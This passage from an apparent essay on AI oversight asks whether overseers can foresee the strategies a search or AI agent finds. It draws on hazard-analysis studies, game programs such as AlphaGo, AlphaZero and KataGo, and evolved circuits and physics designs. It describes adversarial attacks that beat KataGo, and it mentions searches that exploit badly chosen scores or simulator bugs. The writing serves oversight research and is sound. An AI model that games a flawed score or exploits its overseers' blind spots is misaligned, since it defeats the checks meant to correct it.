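where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the person becomes aware of more, and E and F are any two events they already had in mind. Traffic and breakdowns have to share the remaining 75% in the old ratio of 60 to 40, so they get 45% and 30%. If B had learned about the gate because the van got stuck behind it, B would also have ordinary evidence about lateness, and the ratio could change for that reason.

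Something similar happened in one of the fault-tree groups. Students with the full tree judged battery trouble 1.37 times as common as fuel trouble, and those whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches judged it 1.40 times as common. The second group compared the named causes in almost the same way but assigned too little probability to causes not listed. The mechanics do not fit this pattern, since their ratio fell from 4.3 to 2.1.

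B can believe that the list is incomplete without being able to say what is missing. In Schipper's model, nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event, because knowing this would require having that event in mind. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) credits Dekel and colleagues with making explicit, in 1998, the closely related point that people cannot be aware of their own unawareness. But people can believe in general that there is something they haven't thought of, and Schipper points to several attempts to model this.

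A third dispatcher, C, believes it and gives 48% to traffic, 32% to breakdowns and 20% to "something else". When C hears about the gate, most of the gate's probability can come out of that 20% reserve. If the gate deserves 25%, the reserve was too small and the other figures have to come down as well. Even before C hears about the gate, the reserve justifies general precautions such as setting off half an hour early, but it gives C no reason to bring the key.

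Choosing the size of the reserve is difficult. The fault-tree results suggest that unaided guesses will be too low. Past lists can help if someone went back to see what they had missed, and statisticians can estimate the number of missing items from how much independent lists overlap. An overseer can also name some of the kinds of problem that have not been investigated, such as fires, which is much more useful than saying that there may be other problems. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) says that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

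### Things people could not have listed

All the studies so far measure what people could have thought of but didn't. People wrote every item in the reference lists, so these studies can't count strategies that people wouldn't think of no matter how long they tried.

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues that there must be a great deal that humans cannot conceive. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have left us with roughly the minimum thinking ability that an omnivore on the African savanna needed. For example, we can hold only about seven items in working memory. Wolpert also argues from other species, all of which, as far as we can tell, lack the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all of n cases so far have had some property, the next has it with probability (n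 + 1)/(n + 2). With billions of species, this makes it almost certain that humans lack those abilities too.

Wolpert admits that the statistical argument is crude. The rule depends on the next case coming from the same pool as the others, and humans are unusual in the relevant trait, since no other species has built anything like modern science. The argument about energy is better, but language and technology have taken people far beyond what their working memory alone would allow. Even if Wolpert is right, his conclusion is about the whole of physical reality, and someone who can't grasp that may still be able, in principle, to list every sensible way to route a van. In most practical domains, I expect time and patience to limit overseers well before a lack of concepts does. The exceptions would be domains where a search can exploit physics or mathematics that nobody has worked out.

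### Checklists, teams and AI assistants

Overseers can use checklists, bring in more people and ask an AI system what they have forgotten, rather than working only from memory. Each of these seems to help them foresee more strategies.

In the third year of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, the teams wrote security requirements before and after they used STRIDE. At first they assumed that some sort of login existed, but after using STRIDE they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that time out and a way for customers to check that they were dealing with the real system. There were only four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the problem. Still, the checklist apparently helped the teams, even though they went on to overlook two thirds of its entries.

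Adding people helps most when they miss different things. If each team finds 36% of the threats and the teams miss threats independently, two teams together find 1 − 0.64² ≈ 59% and five find about 89%. Teams with the same training will probably find fewer. People with different knowledge may find things that the others would have missed however hard they worked. At MacGregor's first facility, the five causes that the second method could not have found from the drawings involved details such as the equipment's location and maintenance, which only the site's staff would have known.

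AI systems can already produce long lists of possible weaknesses. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested a tool they had built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave it diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately insecure applications with 70 known weaknesses between them. In its best configuration, the tool covered 65, while Microsoft's threat-modelling tool covered 39 and missed all ten weaknesses in a bank's AI customer support. The researchers did not count false alarms, and the applications may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers changed their names. The 70 weaknesses were also all ones that somebody knew how to plant, so a high score shows good coverage only of known kinds of flaw.

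Their results also allow a rough check on whether repeated runs miss different weaknesses. On the larger application, which had 63 weaknesses, one configuration missed 9 and another missed 11. If the omissions had been independent, both would have missed 63 × (9/63) × (11/63) ≈ 1.6. Running the same model again helped, but the merged list still missed 5, about three times as many as independence would predict.

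Reading an AI's list may also change what the overseer thinks of. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who read one first will adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard it doesn't mention. Siddique guesses that checking takes up 60 to 70% of their effort, but did not measure it. The fault-tree experiment makes the general worry plausible, because people given a ready-made list there also missed what it left out. Siddique's remedies take little effort, so they are worth adopting anyway. People and the AI system can write separate lists and merge them afterwards, or the people can write theirs first and then ask the system what they missed.

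When the search process is an AI agent, an assistant built on the same model has an advantage that it would not offer a hazard analyst. The agent may well miss the same strategies the assistant misses, so their shared blind spots matter less. But the agent can make thousands of attempts with a score to guide it, and an assistant that writes one list in advance will not find as much.

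## What game-playing programs found that experts had not

Researchers can usually check an expert's list of strategies only against a longer list, which may also have gaps. A few chess endings are an exception, because they have so few pieces that a computer can work out the correct result of every position and show exactly where the experts were wrong. In most other games nobody knows what perfect play looks like, so researchers have less direct evidence that a program has found something better. They can see that the program wins, that stronger programs choose the same moves, or that experts start to copy it.

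### Endings that a computer has solved

An endgame database is a complete table of perfect play for chess positions with few pieces. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built one for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recalls Thompson explaining the method to him in a parked car. It works backwards from finished games:

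1. List every legal position with these four pieces. There are about 1.9 million.
2. Give a 0 to every position in which the rook's side is checkmated.
3. Take back one move from each of those. The queen's side can give mate at once from the resulting positions, so they get a 1.
4. Find the positions in which every move by the rook's side leads to a position that already has a number. They get a 2.
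5. Carry on in the same way until no more positions qualify.

Each number is the total of both sides' moves until mate. The highest was 61, so the side with the queen never needs more than 31 moves of its own to win from a winning position.

The same method solves a much simpler game, in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile and whoever faces an empty pile loses. The empty pile gets a 0. Piles of one and two get a 1, because the player can clear them. A pile of three gets a 2, because the player has to leave one or two. Continuing the table reveals a simple rule: always leave a multiple of three. Thompson's table also gave the best move in every position, but nobody could find a rule in it.

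Chess masters thought the queen's win was easy. At a tournament in New Jersey, Thompson and Friedel invited top players to demonstrate it against the database's defence, and they repeatedly failed. Walter Browne, three times US champion, couldn't win within 50 moves from a position that needs 31. He knew the position was won, and presumably knew the general plan, but he couldn't find the moves. The ending could still be learned: Peter Leko, then a 14-year-old prodigy, also failed at first, but he worked out a method in his head that night and played it flawlessly at breakfast. These accounts are one man's recollections, told decades later.

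In the ending of two bishops against a knight, experts were wrong about the result itself. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz wrote in 1851 that the bishops could not win if the defender reached a certain position in a corner. Every authority since then had agreed, according to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), published in EG, a magazine about chess endings. In 1972 EG's editor, John Roycroft, showed that the bishops could force the defender out of the corner, but he couldn't tell whether the defender would reach the same position in another corner.

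When Thompson asked which five-piece ending to examine, Roycroft suggested two bishops against a knight. The resulting database showed that the bishops win from the Kling and Horwitz position and from nearly every other position, though they may need up to 66 moves.

Roycroft divided the longest win into five phases. The attacking king first frees its trapped bishops, which takes 11 or 12 moves. The defender then takes another 14 or 15 to reach the supposedly safe corner, and a manoeuvre similar to Roycroft's from 1972 forces the defender out again. Next come about 23 moves that were in no book, and which Roycroft found at times full of "excruciating slowness and mystery". The defender loses the knight in the last dozen or so moves. Roycroft had therefore foreseen how the defender could be forced out of the corner, but nobody had foreseen the 23 or so moves that follow, on which the win depends.

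A confident claim that something is impossible ("the bishops cannot win from here") can be false even after 132 years of expert attention. We can't infer from this case how often experts are wrong about endings, because Roycroft chose one whose verdict he had already questioned.

A database can play strangely when it scores different moves equally. Thompson's program sometimes gave up its queen in a drawn position, because the game would be a draw either way. A human player would have kept the queen and hoped for the opponent to make a mistake.

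### Moves that experts knew and had rejected

Nobody had written down the 23 mysterious moves. In other games, experts often knew about the better option and had decided against it.

Backgammon players used to play the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", or leaving a single piece on a valuable point and hoping to cover it before the opponent hits it. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, rated "splitting" higher, which means separating the two pieces furthest from home. Players already knew both moves, so the program differed from them only in how it ranked the two.

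TD-Gammon formed its opinions by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one:

V(before) ← V(before) + α · [V(after) − V(before)],

where V is the estimated result and α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. If the program puts its chance of winning at 50% before a move and 60% after it, and α is 0.1, the first estimate rises to 51%. Over hundreds of thousands of games, information about who finally won spreads back to the opening.

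According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), computer rollouts later confirmed that splitting was better, and it became the standard choice for all three rolls. A rollout plays the same position to the end many times with fresh dice and averages the results. Rollouts are good evidence, though weaker than a database because the programs playing are imperfect. Engines stronger than TD-Gammon have since appeared, as *PureTD* (2026) notes, so experts no longer have to rely on the program that first suggested the change.

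TD-Gammon corrected the experts without being clearly better than they were. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, reports that a version trained on 300,000 games lost to top professionals by 13 points over 51 games, and that one trained on 800,000 lost by 7 points over 38. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the version that learned without human knowledge as an intermediate player, and credits the world-class version partly to features that people had designed by hand.

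The poker program Libratus also broke with expert habit. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that a human player facing a $100 pot would usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 when feeling bold. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. An opponent with the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing. Top players knew such bets were possible but associated them with bad players who went all in for no reason. The bets work only with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs.

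Libratus beat professional poker players in 2017 even though every evening they received a log of all the hands it had held, which players normally never see. The win shows that its strategy as a whole was good, but not how much its huge bets contributed. Better evidence for the bets is that professionals later adopted them, since professionals lose money if they copy a bad idea. Pluribus, a later program that beat professionals at six-player poker, developed the same strategy further.

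AlphaGo's move 37, the shoulder hit on the fifth line, was another option that players knew and had ruled out. Silver remembers that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move surprised Lucas Baker of DeepMind, who was explaining the match to colleagues who had helped build the program. He told them he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game, and they spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo might be planning. Fan Hui, who had lost to the program five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that no experienced player would have chosen the move.

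Fan Hui adds that the 1 in 10,000 estimate came from AlphaGo's own calculations, so the program played the move even though it had calculated that people almost never would. It is harder to establish whether the move was the best one. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, calls it critical to winning the game, and Silver says that Go players now consider it reasonable. Both men helped create AlphaGo, and nobody has solved Go, so the move can't be checked against a known best one.

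Experts sometimes reject a strong strategy because it is risky, which can be sensible. In the board game Diplomacy, players control European powers before the First World War. Meta's program Diplodocus, which played a version without negotiation, ran Germany mainly as a naval power. This left its western border almost undefended, but most players of France did not attack, because a German fleet seemed no threat to them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a sister program, found the approach extremely effective and copied parts of it. He still won't play the full German opening, even though he suspects it would improve his average, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

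These cases make the checklists discussed earlier look less useful. A longer list would not have helped the backgammon players, because splitting was already on it and they had misjudged it. The cases may be unrepresentative, since discoveries with names, such as an overbet or a shoulder hit, are easier to retell. Still, an overseer should probably keep a record of the strategies they have rejected, with the reasons, and have the search test some of them.

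### What Go professionals did next

If experts overlook good moves out of habit, seeing a stronger player should change how they play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for such a change in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021.

Each move's score comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program much stronger than any person. KataGo chose its own move in the same position, then estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own move and 52% after the professional's, the professional's move scores 97.

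The average quality of professional Go players' moves changed little over the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply. About 40% of all the professionals' moves matched those of KataGo, a Go program. But two generations of full-time study had done little to improve the rest, which suggests that the professionals would not soon have found the better moves on their own.

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from earlier games. If the first nine moves of a game had occurred in an earlier game but the first ten had not, then move 10 was the novel move. Novel moves came earlier after 2016. In a regression that controlled for the player and the move number, novel moves before 2016 scored on average about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. After 2016, that gap shrank by 0.52 points, to about 0.09.

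There is fairly convincing evidence that professionals learned something more general from the programs than a list of moves to memorise. The improvement appears even in the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in moves made just after the opponent had departed from KataGo's choice. It also appears in moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that had never occurred before.

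The study uses KataGo to evaluate play, so players who learned to favor the moves it rates highly would score better even where its ratings were wrong. This seems a minor problem for most positions, because KataGo easily beats these players. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a Go program, and other things changed after 2016, including how players train.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, date the start of the change earlier. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. To do this, they added a stone at random and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together in KataGo's estimates of who will control each point. A high value means one move can affect several fights at once. In professional games this value was fairly stable from 1980 to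 2007 and started to climb after 2008, not long after the first promising tree-search programs appeared. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a high level.

The two results are compatible, since one study measures quality and the other style. But the programs of 2008 were too weak for professionals to learn much from them, so the early part of the rise may have had other causes. Cerioli and colleagues also mention earlier research in which players who used AI converged on fewer patterns. Studying with a strong program may help experts anticipate some new strategies while others drop out of use, and the ones that remain will be those the program plays most often.

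### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go data show that professionals improved, but not what they learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract particular ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games, and teach them to four of the world's best chess players. Their procedure had four main steps.

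Researchers first collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. An idea that only one version uses is likely to be difficult.

Next, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. When the network evaluates a position, it produces a long list of internal numbers, z. The researchers looked for a direction v in the space of these numbers that satisfied

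v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the lines, while using as few of the numbers as possible. A direction that keeps separating good plans from worse ones may represent an idea behind the choice. They called such a direction a concept.

They then kept only the concepts that were teachable, meaning that training on examples of the concept improved an earlier version of AlphaZero that had rarely found the right moves. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept also had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

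Finally, Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into puzzles. Each grandmaster solved one set, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for that set, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They give the scores as percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
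| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle White has to decide where to put a bishop early in the game. The grandmaster chose the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White gains from the detour even though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and carry on developing the other pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

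Provoking a pawn in this way is an old trick, and the grandmaster called the move "clever" as soon as they saw the analysis. The unfamiliar part was the queen sacrifice that the trick made possible four moves later. The grandmaster had found none of the four answers for this concept beforehand and two out of four afterwards.

One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which was about valuing space more than material. In the first set, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed the queen manoeuvre meant to follow it. In the second, the grandmaster rejected the right pawn advance because a rook move seemed to answer it. AlphaZero pushed the pawn further, because it evaluated the rook as badly placed. Someone can therefore choose the right move for incomplete reasons and be no better prepared for the next one.

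All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. I find this encouraging but not conclusive. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so the second set may just have been easier. And after a dozen puzzles with odd solutions, a strong player might learn to distrust the natural move without grasping any particular concept.

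The scores may also understate how often the players thought of AlphaZero's moves. In the second test, grandmasters often mentioned its move in their comments and then chose another. A grandmaster who is winning will often simplify the position to reduce the risk of a blunder, while AlphaZero doesn't tire and gains nothing by winning sooner. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably good decisions for a human who has to play the rest of the game.

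### Human ideas that programs found again

Stories about surprising moves leave out the times a program did what people expected. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and rediscovered all the joseki that people used during its 40 days of training. Joseki are standard sequences for the corners of a Go board, which players had refined over many centuries. The program later replaced some of them with its own versions, which professionals now study.

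Earlier work by McGrath and colleagues found human-like concepts in AlphaZero's chess network too. Schut and colleagues tested their method on concepts that people had already labelled, looking for directions in the network's internal numbers that separate positions with a given concept from positions without it. On new positions, the separation held 92% of the time for a set of strategic themes from a standard collection of chess puzzles, and 76% of the time for concepts used by the engine Stockfish. Finding a concept in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, but at least some of these concepts seem to influence AlphaZero's moves. When the researchers nudged the internal numbers in the direction of a strategic theme, the network could solve more of the puzzles on that theme.

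Small programs can rediscover human theory too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Dharna and colleagues describe learning agents that arrived at tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy in which a player cooperates first and betrays only a player who has betrayed them. Agents in a follow-up study discovered a subtler strategy that extorts points from an opponent, which human theorists had identified only about a decade earlier. If the researchers had run the experiment before then, people would now describe the strategy as a machine's discovery.

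Much of what a strong search process finds overlaps with what experts already know, at least in games that people have studied for centuries. A younger field has less theory for the search to rediscover, so more of the results may surprise an overseer.

### The attack that strong programs missed

Programs also miss strong moves. Lee Sedol's move 78 led to his only win against AlphaGo, which had given it the same low probability of being played by a human as its own move 37. AlphaGo's search initially does little analysis of moves that its network rates as unlikely, so it may hardly have examined move 78 before Lee played it.

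*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) revealed a much larger oversight. Researchers trained a program only to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network to see which replies were likely. The attacking program loses to amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo's 2022 network, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

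*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the main trick, called the cyclic attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones, which now form a ring. KataGo misses many chances to rescue the ring and continues to rate its position as winning long after the ring is beyond saving. The attack also works against other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

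It took a search process to find this weakness, but people can understand it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can carry out the attack themselves and easily explain to a novice how to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was already in place, because KataGo's developer had added cyclic positions to the program's training games. For the second, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training against a series of new attackers. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

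Each defence stopped the original attack, or nearly so. The researchers then trained new attackers against the defended programs.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
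| After nine rounds of training | cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the project. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from capturing one in return. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

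The defences partly worked. Another attacker, trained separately against the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing power. But none of the three defences stopped every new attacker, and the successful attackers often needed only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program they beat. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so we can't tell from the results whether today's Go programs are still vulnerable.

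The transformer result makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so it may never reach the positions that expose them. Human players had not needed to look for such positions either, because building a doomed group and hoping the opponent will encircle it is not a way to win an ordinary game of Go.

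KataGo's record in 2022 was a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent that was weaker than an amateur but whose moves exploited its flaws. The record came from games against opponents who were trying to play well, and anyone relying on it would have been almost certain that KataGo could beat such a weak player.

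## Unforeseen solutions in engineering design and mathematics

An attacker who wants to beat a Go program still has to place one stone at a time on a board with 361 points, so the program's overseers can list the legal moves. Engineers who run a search on physical parts can't make such a list, because the parts warm up, leak current and disturb their neighbours, and a design may use any of these effects that raise its score. Some designs only exploit a badly chosen score or a bug in a simulator, while others do what their overseers wanted by means that nobody had listed.

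### Two collections of surprises

Many of the known examples come from two collections. Lehman and colleagues compiled the older one by writing to the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and sorted them into four groups: scores that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that the search exposed, valid solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and resemblances to biology. The experimenters told their own stories and became co-authors.

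Dharna and colleagues extended the project to AI in general. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and 10 come from interviews, blog posts and other public sources. They advertised for anecdotes on social media and approached researchers who had already told them a good story, for example over drinks at a conference. Their call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe".

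Neither collection can show how often searches surprise people, because nobody has counted the surprising searches or the total number of searches. Suppose one laboratory runs 1,000 searches, another runs 20, and each is surprised ten times. Both can submit ten stories, although their rates of surprise are 1% and 50%.

These collections could overstate or understate how often searches surprise researchers. People don't submit stories about searches that returned what everyone expected, and Lehman and colleagues call their own selection a "greatest hits" collection. They also point out that researchers usually fix whatever went wrong, run the experiment again and publish only the final version, so many surprises never reach print. They suggest surveying researchers about how often surprises happen. The collections are much better evidence that a certain kind of surprise is possible than of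 how common it is, and a few cases are documented well enough to show how the surprise came about.

### A circuit that used disconnected cells

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that tells apart two square-wave tones, one at 1 kHz and the other at 10 kHz. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

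The task would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. The circuit had to consist of 100 logic cells in one corner of a chip that a computer can rewire. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while each wave lasts roughly 100,000 times longer. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible.

It takes 1,800 bits to specify what the cells do and how they connect, so there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible configurations. The algorithm started with 50 random ones and repeated four steps:

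1. Load each configuration onto the real chip.
2. Play ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in random order.
3. Add up the output voltage during each tone, and score the circuit by how much the totals for the two tones differ.
4. Keep the best configuration and breed 49 others from high-scoring parents, with about three random bit changes in each.

The score was proportional to

|k₁ · (total output during 1 kHz tones) − k₂ · (total output during 10 kHz tones)|,

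where k₁ and k₂ are constants that differ by less than 1%. Thompson set them so that a circuit which merely copied its input would score zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects favoured such useless circuits, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier score had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and it failed because it gave the search no credit for small improvements. The search found the circuit, but a person had to work out what to reward.

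The best of the first 50 circuits output 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and about 600 generations later the last stray spikes disappeared. The run took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 circuits, at five seconds each. On an oscilloscope, the final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

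Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed, using a program that froze randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and left each frozen if the circuit still worked just as well. About half of the cells and wires had some path to the output, so the rest should have had no effect on it. But some of the cells with no path to the output turned out to be necessary. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

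Lehman and colleagues note that the circuit also depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. In later tests, the circuit seemed completely inactive during each input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end its output reflected how long the pulse had been. Neither a simulation nor a replica built from separate chips reproduced this behavior, and parts of the mechanism remained unexplained.

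Thompson had asked for a circuit that tells the tones apart, so the result was no great surprise, but the way it worked was. Disconnected cells affected the circuit's behavior, which any digital designer would have ruled out. An overseer who approved the circuit after watching the oscilloscope would have been right that it worked on that chip at that temperature, but might have been wrong about the next chip off the production line.

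Running the search on real hardware made this possible. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a paper on a related experiment, explains that circuits tested in the physical world can use features of their environment that the experimenter never specified. In a simulation, a circuit could have used electromagnetic coupling only if someone had written it into the model. Bugs aside, a simulator therefore makes the set of possible solutions smaller and easier to know, but it also excludes some that would work.

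Some evolved hardware has been good enough to use. Dharna and colleagues mention evolved antennas that NASA used in space in the 2000s. These antennas had to work far from the laboratory, so they could not depend on one room's temperature as Thompson's circuit did.

### Layouts that physicists would have rejected

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes their relative length by less than the width of a proton. People designed the layout of the mirrors and lasers over decades. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better layouts.

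Even ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, each with its own settings to tune. The researchers simulated a single large grid of components so that they didn't have to go through the layouts one at a time. A mirror that lets all light through has the same effect as no mirror, so changing the numbers that describe the grid also changes the layout. A grid of three by three units has up to 187 such numbers. Their program, Urania, improved thousands of random starting points in small steps and removed components that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

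For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues also tuned more than 50 settings of Voyager, a human design for the next generation of LIGO. If a new design still did better, the reason had to be its layout. More than 50 designs did better. The best one for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average in the relevant range of frequencies. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can see 4.1 times as far, and the number of events grows with the volume of space it covers, so it should observe

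4.1³ ≈ 69 times as many.

The best supernova design was 1.6 times as sensitive on average, which would give about four times as many events.

These figures come from simulations that leave out noise from heat. When the researchers calculated that noise for three simplified designs, those with very short light paths had far too much of it, and the designs had to be optimised again with a minimum path of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. The researchers also say the designs still need detailed study to establish whether the detectors could be controlled and how much lost light they would tolerate. The designs are promising, but simulation is a much weaker test than the one Thompson's circuit passed as physical hardware.

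The researchers could explain some of the designs afterwards. In LIGO, one laser shines on a beam splitter at the corner, which divides the light between the arms. In most of the designs they examined, light enters the arms from the sides and meets at the corner. The all-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser. Another design amplifies the signal a thousandfold by letting light push on 10-gram mirrors, which is a new version of a known effect.

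*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) includes Rana Adhikari's account of one AI-generated detector design. The first outputs were messy and had no symmetry. Even after his team cleaned them up, Adhikari said he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The design sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. After months of work, the team concluded that this probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tested in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about it. Because the number of detectable events grows with the cube of sensitivity, LIGO would have detected a third to a half more events.

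Making a design understandable can reduce its performance. Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler version of the neutron-star detector. If that loss holds across the whole range, the gain falls from 69 times as many events to about nine times as many. Most of the designs have not been simplified this way. Many of the tricks in them are still completely alien to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

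How long it takes to explain a design also depends on how the search represents it. According to Scientific American, Krenn's group needed days or weeks to understand the output of MELVIN, his first program for designing quantum experiments, but could understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. An overseer may therefore be able to get plans that are easier to understand by choosing a different search, without learning more physics.

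### Known to someone else

Krenn had a similar surprise in 2014, years before the detectors, when he used the program MELVIN to search for experiments that would entangle photons in more complex ways. Entangled photons share a joint state, so two of them might always have the same colour, whichever colour that is. With three possible colours, the entanglement has three dimensions. Krenn gave the program two crystals and enough resources for two pairs of photons, which he calculated could produce at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, he found that the program had reached 10.

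Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and under quantum mechanics both possibilities remained open at once. This made the photons' crystal of origin another property that could be entangled. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn discovered that the idea resembled a famous experiment he had never heard of, done by Leonard Mandel's group in the early 1990s.

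He told Dharna and colleagues about this long afterwards, so hindsight could have affected the details. But a calculated limit of 9 is harder to misremember than a vague feeling that something wouldn't work. Once the group understood the trick, they extended it to many other cases by hand. They counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs, and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of integer sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Physicists now use that connection to design experiments themselves.

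Something similar happened with entanglement swapping, which entangles two particles that have never interacted. When Krenn's student Soren Arlt searched for the best way to do it, the result looked nothing like Zeilinger's design from 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The new design was simpler than Zeilinger's and used ideas from another part of quantum optics. A separate mathematical analysis supported the design, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

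The searches found solutions that were new to the people running them, though often already partly known to science. The ring in the gravitational-wave detector relied on Russian theory, and MELVIN's tenth dimension relied on Mandel's experiment. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, Urania rediscovered many standard techniques as well as finding more unusual ones.

Searches have also arrived at designs found in nature. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that evolved from blocks of simulated material. Some developed opposing pairs of muscles and crawled like inchworms, while others used stiff, bone-like material to support long legs and moved somewhat like a galloping horse. In Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves, some programs evolved into parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. Other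 programs then evolved immunity, and parasites of the parasites appeared.

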